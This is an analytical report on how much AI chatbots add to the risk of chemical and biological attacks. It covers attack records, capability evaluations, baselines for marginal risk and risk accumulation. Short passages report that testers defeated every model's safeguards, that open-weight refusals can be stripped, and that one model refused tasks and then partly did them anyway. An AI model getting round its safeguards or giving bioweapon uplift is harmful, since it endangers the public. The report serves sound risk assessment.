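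The Norwegian case seems to support a different conclusion from the one Brent and McKelvey draw. According to the blog post, Breivik had to do more than follow written instructions. He chose between alternatives as conditions required and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. He seems to have acquired tacit knowledge by himself, through practice. The case is therefore good evidence that a determined person can manage without a teacher, but poor evidence that he can skip the practice. A chatbot might well shorten that practice, as Amodei fears, but Breivik did not have one.

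Known cases of people who taught themselves to make a weapon are a biased sample, because successes are more likely to be reported than failures. Suppose that 200 people try to make something dangerous from written sources. Of these, 150 lose interest, 40 fail at some step and stop, nine hurt themselves or alarm a neighbour, and one succeeds. The success would be widely reported, along with the person's notes, while most of the other 199 would leave no trace. A researcher looking for cases in which somebody learned from the internet would therefore find the one that worked. The researcher could conclude from it that success is possible without formal training, but not that it is likely, without knowing how many people had tried.

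The same caution applies to Aum, whose failure shows that money and some scientists don't guarantee a biological weapon, but not how often a similar group would fail. People who worry about rare catastrophes may still reasonably care more about Breivik than about the 199, since one success could be enough to cause one. For them, a single example of success is useful evidence if it involves the kind of weapon they worry about.

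Breivik's example is weakest as evidence that the barrier to biological weapons is low. His manifesto advocated such weapons, but the bomb he used was a conventional explosive. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium he wrote about or the ability to produce it, though perhaps he never tried.

### Chemistry and biology

Danzig thought Aum got further with chemical weapons than with biological ones because they depend less on hands-on skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the launch of his report, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). With chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". He was describing trained people and did not claim that a recipe would be enough for a beginner.

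Instructions are easier to transfer in chemistry than in biology because a pure compound has the same properties in every laboratory, while living organisms are unpredictable, as Lentzos and colleagues stress.

Quantity is a separate obstacle for chemical weapons. A poison harms only the people it reaches in a sufficient dose, so a poisoner who wants ten times as many victims needs roughly ten times as much poison and starting material. Governments control many of these starting materials, called precursors. A larger project also means more purchases, more storage and more accidents, each of which gives somebody a chance to notice. Even a perfect explanation of a reaction from a chatbot would not remove these obstacles.

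Some biological agents reproduce, so a small sample can grow into a large one, and a contagious disease can keep spreading without further effort from the attacker. The amount he starts with therefore hardly limits the harm. This is why people who worry about the worst cases concentrate on biology, although nearly all recorded casualties come from other kinds of weapon. The difficulty lies in getting the right organism, keeping it alive and potent, and avoiding infection while handling it. Analysts also count toxins, the poisons that living things make, as biological, but toxins do not reproduce, so the amount an attacker has limits the harm, as with any other poison.

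The same quality of explanation therefore probably takes a trained person further towards a chemical weapon than towards a biological one. Materials and quantity limit the harm a chemical weapon can do, but the harm would be far greater if an explanation removed the last obstacle to a biological weapon.

### The record of attempts

Aum and Breivik are memorable cases, which is a reason to doubt that they are representative. In *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2021) complain that most research on CBRN terrorism relies on theory or on a handful of prominent cases. They introduced a database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), which contained 517 events from 1990 to 2017. START, the University of Maryland terrorism research centre that maintains it, includes failed attempts, plots, and what it calls proto-plots as well as ideologically motivated attacks.

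START has since extended the data to June 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. These are known to have killed 546 people, about sixteen a year worldwide, and injured at least 5,845. He found confirmed deaths in only 65 of the attacks, but for another 28 the public record doesn't show whether anyone died. The true totals are probably higher. Zanders's injury figure for the Tokyo attack alone would account for almost all of the 5,845, so the two sources presumably count injuries differently.

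Chemical agents featured in 83.5% of the attacks and biological agents in 9.9%, or 28 cases. Every biological attack or attempt in the data since 2011 has involved a toxin, which cannot reproduce. Biological agents appear in 22.3% of all events, including plots that never became attacks. By these figures, about one in five biological events got as far as an attempt, compared with about half of chemical ones. This fits Danzig's view that biology is harder, although police may also step in earlier when they hear of a biological plot, and some plotters considered both kinds of agent.

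Of 32 plots involving such weapons that the plotters are known to have abandoned, at least twelve led to a later plot with conventional weapons. This complicates any estimate of how much harm a chatbot adds. If it helps someone persist with a chemical plot that he would otherwise have dropped for a bomb, the added harm is the difference in harm between the two attacks, which could be large, small or negative.

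Binder also finds that most of these attackers had little chemical or biological skill. In START's separate data on individuals, which include ordinary criminals, twelve people carried out plots that killed five or more victims each, 203 in all. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. So someone can kill many people with a toxic substance without knowing much, and a chatbot would have had little knowledge to add for that sort of crime. This conclusion does not extend to large attacks that depend on sophisticated biology, but there are hardly any in the record to learn from.

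The record has gaps, probably the largest of them for failures. START uses only public sources, and it thinks the United States features heavily in its data partly because American courts are more open. Nobody in authority noticed Aum's first biological attacks. When neighbours later complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. Had the cult stopped before that attack, its biological programme might be missing from every database, and researchers would have less evidence that such programmes fail.

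Ideologically motivated events rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000, with a few bad years. Over the same period, the internet gave everyone access to far more scientific information. If a lack of explicit knowledge had been the main obstacle for attackers, one would expect more attempts, or at least more ambitious ones. Binder does see growing sophistication in one group, insurgents who use chemical weapons, but they often have territory, money and time. Counter-terrorism also expanded greatly after 2001, which may have hidden an effect of the internet on other attackers. The data end in June 2024, too early to show much about chatbots.

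## What can a chatbot add to a library and a search engine?

Because attacks offer so little evidence, researchers have mostly studied the chatbots themselves. One of the first studies was *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). In a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots about ways to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, explained in outline how scientists obtain them, pointed to published protocols, and suggested what a person without laboratory skills might do instead. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified any.

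The exercise is useful for identifying the kinds of help a chatbot can give, but it doesn't measure how much that help adds. No group worked without chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is impossible to tell how much they would have found without the chatbots. They had also heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and they accept that the chatbots of 2023 could not guide a non-expert through the whole process. However, they thought the published protocols were so detailed that a reader hardly needed help to follow them, which is hard to reconcile with the experience of the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan.

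### Finding, gathering and explaining

A chatbot reduces the searching a person has to do, as OpenAI's testers found in 2023, and this is the least disputed of its additions. A search engine works best for someone who knows the right words. A gardener with brown rings on his tomato leaves will get much further with a search engine once he knows the name of the disease, but he can describe the rings to a chatbot without knowing it.

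A chatbot also gathers scattered sources. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* lists this among the main differences from a search engine, which leaves the reader to open ten pages and reconcile them. Judge Warren worried about the same selecting and sorting in 1979, but Morland did it by hand for one article, while a chatbot does it again for every question. The reader often can't see which sources went into the answer, or whether it makes sense to combine them.

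The best evidence on gathering information comes from protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI says that models take seconds to write detailed protocols that would take an expert several hours. AISI scored these protocols out of ten, with any score below five meaning that at least one essential part was missing. Models first passed five in late 2024, and laboratory work later confirmed that some of the protocols were feasible.

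A chatbot can also fit those protocols to the reader's level of knowledge. A book has a fixed level of detail, but a chatbot can write for an expert or a beginner and explain any word the reader doesn't know. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people using only the internet (the plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from chances, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% of the chatbot group did, which would still be a large difference. Because the comparison group had the internet, the result is a suitable measure of what chatbots add to searching. However, the study tested what people could write, not what they could do in a lab.

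Unlike a book, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. It replies at once and can use what the user said earlier in the conversation. People can also ask a teacher or strangers on an internet forum, but a stranger may take days to reply and may wonder why anyone wants to know. A plotter who asks a professor for help risks arousing suspicion, the kind of risk that kept Aum away from legitimate suppliers. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. This fits Amodei's picture of a patient tutor, but the keener or abler participants may simply have asked more questions.

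### Diagnosing what went wrong

Lentzos and colleagues disagree with Amodei mainly about trial and error, so a chatbot's most important addition may be help finding out why a step has failed. The best-known measure of this help is the Virology Capabilities Test, the 2025 written test on which OpenAI's o3 scored about twice the expert virologists' average of 22.1%. According to its maker, SecureBio, the test has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, and some require reading an image. The questions cover methods that could be used for both research and harm, but leave out anything overtly hazardous.

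According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the test's question writers tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. The experts who took the test could also use the internet. So a model that beats them is doing something that specialists searching the internet did not manage in the test. The underlying facts may still all be public, in pieces that nobody had put together.

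The experts' low score is partly due to the marking. In the recommended format, each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking out every true one and no false one. For example, on a question with six statements, an expert who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will score about 53%. A model with more than twice the experts' score may therefore be only moderately better at judging each statement.

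Scores have risen since o3, which already outperformed 94% of the experts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored every expert. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a newer OpenAI model on the same test, so 52.0% may no longer be the highest score.

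Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. Reflection, which makes one called Beam, compared 13 of them in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), using the 107 questions without images from a revised version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, while Beam scored 52% and experts scored 21.1%. Reflection ran these tests itself, and results without the image questions can't be compared directly with SecureBio's 52.0%. But the models' lead over the experts is too large to be explained by these limitations.

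AISI's tests, which also cover chemistry, had similar results. On questions about failed experiments, experts averaged 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, which would mean a little above 80% where experts averaged 44%. On broader questions, more than 280 in each subject, the best models exceeded the biologists' average of 38% by up to 60% in relative terms. Model performance in chemistry, where experts averaged 48%, was catching up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators have generally paid less attention to chemistry.

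Photographs partly address Ouagrham-Gormley's objection about beginners, because a beginner can show a chatbot the problem instead of describing it. AISI tested models on questions that combined a picture with the kind of text a novice might send, on problems such as contamination. Until 2025 the models' answers were far worse than those of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but in mid-2025 models outperformed experts for the first time. A photograph still doesn't show earlier mistakes, such as using too much heat ten minutes before, and the beginner has to suspect something is wrong before taking one.

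### Unrequested advice and finished work

People can search only for what they know they are missing. According to one explanation mentioned in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Aum's chief biologist failed because he did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A teacher would probably have mentioned the difference without being asked. In 2023, the paper still left open whether existing models taught such subjects any better than search engines did.

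There is less evidence for this addition than for the others, because the experts who write test questions already know what to ask. Relman said a chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, but that is one man's experience. SecureBio's biologists had a similar experience when they gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim. It proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real study that had not yet been published. However, the biologists were experts and could recognise that the plan was good.

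An AI agent can carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search and computer code, so it can do some of the work for users who haven't learned how. AISI tested agents on designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. With only general instructions, the agents could retrieve the right sequences from online databases, but they struggled to join them in the right order. AISI thinks such help might cut the design work from weeks to days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that agents can operate specialised biological software for people who could not use it themselves, though there has been little research on how much this helps novices.

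So far this help is mostly desk work, which makes the first part of a project easier for someone who lacks the expertise. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models beat experts when a task is well documented and mostly involves writing code, and perform closer to the experts' level when it needs biological creativity. In the lab, an agent still needs a person's help. When SecureBio tried one task on a real laboratory robot in June 2025, a human assistant had to give the model the kit instructions, tell it where everything was, and send it photographs.

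### Errors, refusals and being watched

A chatbot can also leave its user worse off than a library would. Books and search results contain many errors, but a search usually turns up several pages, and when they disagree, the reader knows that something may be wrong. A chatbot gives one fluent answer, with nothing to compare it against. In the MIT exercise, Soice and colleagues knew the subject well enough to notice that the chatbots had left out a requirement that made one of their suggestions much harder to carry out.

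Small errors add up over a long procedure. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 36%. An experienced person will catch some of the mistakes, but a novice may not look for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when correcting took more effort or when they thought well of AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues that misleading answers may hinder misuse more than refusals do, because they make a person more confident while directing their effort toward something that won't work.

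That is plausible, but relying on it would be unwise. The same errors mislead students, some could cause an accident, and models should make fewer of them as they improve.

Refusals are a more deliberate obstacle, and developers often add filters to block what the refusals miss. Someone whom a chatbot turns away can still go to the library, so even a perfect refusal removes only what the chatbot would have added. In practice, refusals are imperfect. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 avoided giving explicit protocols but supplied search terms for finding them, and that it refused some computer tasks and then did part of the work anyway. SecureBio thought this behaviour probably limited how much it helped novices, but might still assist experienced people. OpenAI's filters were switched off for these tests, so the public would have met more resistance.

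AISI found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time an expert needed to do this rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The safeguards were weaker for most requests outside biology.

The last difference from a library is that a company running a chatbot on its own computers can monitor conversations, ban users, and alert the police. A librarian may know who borrowed a book, but not which pages the borrower studied or what they plan to do with it. Search engines can record queries, but a few typed words usually reveal less than an hour of conversation.

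Detection by the company could in principle cancel the other effects. Suppose that ten of a thousand plotters would succeed with books alone. A chatbot raises the number to fifteen, but the company spots a third of the plotters in time, so ten succeed. The marginal risk is then zero, even though every plotter has gained uplift. If the company spotted half of them, the world would be safer with the chatbot than without it. The result depends on how many plotters reveal their plans to a chatbot and how often the company notices, and a careful plotter may reveal little.

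Almost none of this applies when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, because no conversation reaches the developer. AISI says that people can cheaply remove the refusals such a model has learned and switch off any extra monitoring, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. Some open-weight models refuse little to begin with. Reflection tested 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should decline. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. All 13 answered at least 97% of the harmless questions, so the three with the highest refusal rates were not simply refusing everything.

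If an open-weight model is nearly as good as the best monitored one, a plotter can use it instead, so monitoring protects mainly against people who are careless or don't know the difference between the two. In late 2025 AISI, citing outside data, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so some users will rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor them too. Developers can also try to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI reports early evidence that this works without damaging a model's harmless abilities, though how well it works in practice is unclear.

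### Why a high score does not establish uplift

The troubleshooting tests measure how well a model answers questions that an expert has written clearly, with the relevant details included. A beginner has to write the question himself. Suppose a model solves 90% of well-described problems, but a beginner notices only half of his problems, describes half of those well enough, and carries out the advice correctly four times in five. If a poor description gets him no useful advice, he will fix 18% of his problems (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). If he could have fixed 12% with a search engine, the uplift is six percentage points, and a perfect model would add only two more. Neither the 18% nor the 12% can be worked out from the model's 90% score alone.

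In Reflection's tests, Kimi K3 scored 50.5% on the virology questions without images, more than twice the expert average. Yet when ten people without a scientific education spent five hours using it to write a plan for a difficult virology project, eight scored zero. With ten people and no group working without AI, this trial can't measure uplift over the internet, and AISI's finding about protocols points the other way. The trial does show that a person can use an expert-level model and get almost nothing usable from it. AISI likewise says that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

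Tests can also understate the risk, because they usually examine one model by itself, whereas a real user might combine several tools, ask again after a failure, or get help from a friend with some training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is therefore unclear whether such evaluations overstate or understate the risk, and calls the evidence on real uplift mixed. Researchers mostly use harmless tasks that resemble weapons work, because studying actual weapons work could break the law or lead to the publication of something dangerous.

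If a model can't answer an expert's clear question, it is unlikely to answer a beginner's muddled one, so a low score gives its developer good reason to think the model adds little. A score above the experts' removes that reason but doesn't prove that the model adds much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models in 2025 with extra safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had no definitive evidence of the danger but could not rule it out.

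## Against what baseline should added risk be measured?

A developer could know exactly how much harm people will do with its new model and still not know how much risk the model adds, because some of that harm would have happened anyway. Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk in the world with the system − risk in the baseline world

Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1.0% without AI, 1.6% with the chatbots already on the market, and 1.7% after a new chatbot joins them. The added risk is 0.7 percentage points if the baseline is a world without AI, but only 0.1 if the baseline includes the existing chatbots. The larger figure includes 0.6 points that earlier chatbots added and the new one did not cause. Using the smaller figure avoids that error but means accepting the earlier increase as normal.

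It also matters whether added risk is reported as an absolute amount or a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

Researchers often prefer to measure added risk rather than total risk because it is easier to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that total risk is very hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and leave little data, but that useful comparisons are still possible. Converting a comparison of abilities into an amount of risk still requires some estimate of the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore first estimates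 the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. For biological weapons, the historical record is so thin that the baseline would have to be based mostly on judgement.

### The baselines in use

| Baseline | What one learns | What one can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | How much further people get with this chatbot than with a search engine | That another chatbot might have helped them just as much |
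| The technology of a fixed past year | How much risk has grown since then | Which model, or which change unrelated to AI, caused the growth |
| The developer's previous model | What the upgrade changes | Everything the previous model had already added |
| Competitors' models | What this company could prevent by acting alone | The risk that the companies have created together |
| Open-weight models | What the release adds to models that nobody can recall | Whether the people in question would find and manage to run those models |

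Tests of models for CBRN risks typically use internet search as the baseline, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies' own rules vary more. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model's danger before safeguards, but could consider other developers' models when deciding which safeguards to require. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors.

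Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce these choices to two. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies.

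Someone who says that information "was already public" has also chosen a baseline, usually without naming it. A procedure in an old journal was public before chatbots existed, but a clear explanation of it may be public only because another company's chatbot will give it to anyone who asks. Someone who counts that explanation as already public is using a post-AI baseline, which includes access created by the technology whose risk is in dispute.

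### What a complete argument needs

Early warnings about dangerous models often had no baseline at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the misuse of open-weight models, which they adapted from computer security. The steps also work for other technologies, such as a free program that teaches people to pick locks:

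1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst says who would misuse the program, how, and with what resources. A bored teenager who opens garden sheds is a different threat from a professional gang.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* People already break into sheds, and the analyst needs to know how often.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* These include padlocks, dogs, neighbours and the police.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Do people with the program open more locks than people with free videos, and would the dog stop them anyway?
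5. *Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.* A better padlock may be cheap, and locksmiths may use the same program to find weak ones.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analyst may be assuming, for example, that the program will not improve much.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues in 2023, warned that people without training could use an open-weight model to obtain and create pandemic viruses. Kapoor and colleagues judged that it identified the threat clearly and covered existing defences in part, but they gave it no credit on the other four steps. For instance, it did not compare the model with information widely available on the internet or discuss controls on buying raw materials. Kapoor and colleagues also cited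 two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet for finding the relevant information. Those studies tested models that developers have long since replaced.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still have reached the right conclusion. They claimed only that such studies were not enough on their own to show an increase in risk, not that there was no increase. When they applied their method to two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open-weight models had made much easier for non-experts to produce.

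They also admit that the framework is not enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it cannot weigh the benefits of release against the risk and does not count the downsides of withholding the model. This is a serious limit, since two models could add the same small risk while one helps thousands of biologists and the other does only what a cheaper tool could do. The framework also covers only known kinds of misuse.

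In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the idea in a report on open-weight models that a presidential order had required. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from each of three baselines: comparable closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open-weight models already in circulation. A risk therefore had to exceed the highest of the three to count.

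NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. But under NTIA's third condition, such a model has no marginal risk, so the warning must rest on another principle, which the chapter does not state.

NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter said that no model at the time offered uplift on CBRN tasks over open sources on the internet, but it also called the comparison between open models and search engines unclear. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights. AISI's later results on virology protocols have made the claim about uplift out of date. NTIA also foresaw that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release, and this difficulty remains.

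### How small increases accumulate

Alaga and Chen worry about post-AI baselines because each new model can look safe enough while the models' combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose ten models come out one after another. Each developer compares its model with the previous one, finds that it raises the risk by 8%, and decides that this is tolerable. After the tenth release, the risk is about 2.16 times what it was at the start (1.08¹⁰), although no developer accepted an increase of more than 8%.

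If developers measured added risk against the original world as a fixed baseline, with a limit of 10%, the second release would exceed the limit, because it brings the total increase to 16.6%. The first release adds 8% of the original risk and the tenth adds 16%, yet both developers report 8%. If every developer slightly underestimates the risk its model adds, and the true increase is 10% each time, the errors compound and the risk after ten releases is about 2.59 times the original.

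The example assumes that each model is more dangerous than everything before it. Ten equally capable models might add little risk after the first, and risk could also grow more slowly if information stopped being the main obstacle or if defences improved. A doubling may be acceptable when the original risk is tiny. But a developer that looks only at the latest increase in risk can't tell whether any of this is true.

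The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep" and also gives arguments against a fixed baseline. The world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 becomes harder to interpret every year. A company that keeps to 2023 standards while its competitors do not may also fall behind without making anyone much safer. Strict standards would burden the Forum's members, so they have an interest in that last argument, but that doesn't make it wrong.

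Comparison with competitors can also let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and they find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. In its policy, OpenAI tried to prevent such a race by promising to stay more protective than the other developer. This would keep OpenAI from being the least protective, but its safeguards could still weaken until they were only slightly better than the other developer's.

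Transport regulators in Europe require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That seems sensible for railways, where new signals usually replace old ones, so the total risk does not rise. But people often keep using older chatbots after a new one is released, so the total risk can rise, and copies of open-weight models remain available indefinitely.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies can count the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly before any competitor has acted, partly because it thinks the others will. In established risk management, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this stage before the analysis of any particular risk. A criterion that depends on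 what competitors do next can change after that analysis is finished.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They do not ask developers to abandon post-AI baselines altogether. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort. Publishing risk figures for both pre-AI and post-AI baselines would be better still, because readers could use the post-AI figure to judge what one release changes and the pre-AI figure to judge how much the risk has grown overall.

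### When an equal model is already available

Developers can reasonably argue that if an equally capable model without safeguards is free to download, a company's refusals do not stop someone planning an attack, who can use that model instead. The refusals still obstruct a virologist with an ordinary question. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk of an open-weight model as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

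The reply is correct under certain conditions. To begin with, the other model must really be as capable and less protected. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models, and a competitor may exaggerate its model's abilities or keep some of its safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues then list three conditions about the people who might misuse the models:

- They must know that the unprotected model exists and can help them.
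- They must be able to switch to it without much trouble.
- They must gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Even if two models are equally capable overall, one may be better at planning and the other at spotting mistakes, so a person with both could get further than a person with only one.

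The first two conditions can matter a good deal. Suppose 100 people want help with something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of success alone and a 15% chance with a model that has no safeguards. Sixty of them know about a suitable open-weight model and can run it. The other forty use only a famous chatbot, which refuses to help. On average, 13 of the 100 succeed. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because an equally capable model is freely available, the average rises to 15. Removing them would have made no difference only if all forty had been ready to switch to the open-weight model.

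The reply is stronger when the unprotected model is open-weight, because nobody can recall such a model and the danger will remain whatever the careful company does. A competitor that runs a closed model can soon restore its safeguards, perhaps because a regulator insists. But people may find open-weight models the hardest to switch to, because of the hardware the largest ones require.

Timing also matters because open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to figures AISI cited in late 2025. If that gap persists, a company with a leading model usually can't give this reply on the day of release, but may be able to within a year. The developer of an open-weight model has to be more careful, because users can modify the model or connect it to new tools after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore holds that a comparison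 on the day of release is not enough to establish how much harm the model could cause later.

### When either system would be enough

Now suppose all the conditions hold. Two unprotected models, A and B, are equally capable, everyone can switch between them, and nobody gains from using both.

| Models available without safeguards | People out of 100 who succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Only A | 15 |
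| Only B | 15 |
| Both | 15 |

The developer of model A uses a world that already has model B as the baseline and finds that A's marginal risk is zero. B's developer does the same with A and also finds zero. Both calculations are correct, yet five more people succeed than if neither model were available.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made any difference given what the other did, so someone who considers only the effects of each separate act would have to say that neither harmed him. Parfit thought this was a mistake. He held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes nothing worse by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest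 group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

On this view, the developers of A and B can't each excuse themselves by blaming the other. But the smallest-group test gives some support to a company that reluctantly follows a competitor. If B's developer would have kept its safeguards had A's developer done so, then A's developer could have prevented the harm alone and is the smallest group. This excuse fails if B's developer would have dropped its safeguards anyway, which outsiders can rarely check.

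Parfit's argument is about responsibility, so it does not show that B's developer could reduce the harm by acting alone, and in the table that developer could not. The argument does imply that the developers, or a government acting on all of them, should also consider what they could achieve together, which requires a baseline with neither model.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill even without that owner's negligence, because four of the five would have had to protect him to prevent the disease. Some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every owner liable.

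Real cases usually lie between full overlap and simple addition. Williams and colleagues consider two AI systems that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the chances are independent, the total is 1.99%, so the second system adds almost as much risk as the first. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that attacks the whole concept, considers three developers who each carry an independent 80% risk. The third raises the total only from 96% to 99.2%. Because a new system adds less when the existing risk is already high, a post-AI baseline can make it look safest when the total risk is highest.

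### Keeping AI out of the internet baseline

A pre-AI baseline avoids these problems but is now hard to construct. Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results in 2024, and other search engines have similar features. A volunteer told to use "only the internet" may therefore read a language model's answer before opening any page. Search and AI use are hard to separate outside experiments too. The physician in the Indian toxin case had used AI-powered searches as well as a chatbot.

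Including AI summaries in the comparison group's search results can change the result of a trial considerably. If 12% of people succeed at a task with ordinary links, 16% with a search engine that adds AI summaries, and 22% with a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points against the first group and six against the second. A researcher could call both comparison groups "internet only", even though the first is a pre-AI baseline and the second is partly post-AI. If someone repeated the trial every year using the internet as it was that year, the baseline would rise even if they hadn't intended to change it. The measured uplift could then shrink even while both groups became more capable.

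Researchers can turn off AI summaries in search results, choose a search engine without them, and check which pages participants opened. They have less control over web pages written by chatbots, and an archive of old pages does not restore the search engine people once used to find them. A comparison group with no exposure to AI would also be somewhat artificial, since few people still search without it. One solution is to compare three groups, one using plain search, one using search as it now exists, and one using a chatbot. This requires more participants, but it separates what AI has already added to search from what the chatbot adds beyond that.

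## How does better help turn into expected harm?

A trial can establish that a chatbot helps ten more people in a hundred finish a task, but a government deciding what to do about the chatbot wants to know how many people it is likely to hurt. To get from one number to the other, analysts need a model of everything else that has to happen. The simplest is a multiplication:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of passing every stage × harm if an attempt succeeds

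The idea of calculating expected harm comes from safety engineering. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, cite a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick that describes a risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet and colleagues treat a model's score on a virology test as an input to this calculation, not as one of these three parts, and complain that most published estimates stop at such scores.

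In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applies a longer version of the formula to biology and rates the evidence for each term. His ratings give a fair idea of which terms are poorly known.

*Attempts* are serious efforts to carry out an attack, which Righetti defines as at least a month of work. He found good data on how many people have the relevant education and money, but little on how many of them would want to attempt an attack. Security services may have unpublished data on this.

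*The probability of passing every stage* is the chance that someone who starts will get through planning, materials, production and delivery without being caught. Experts disagree most about the laboratory work. The evidence on evading controls and detection is somewhat better, but it is still indirect.

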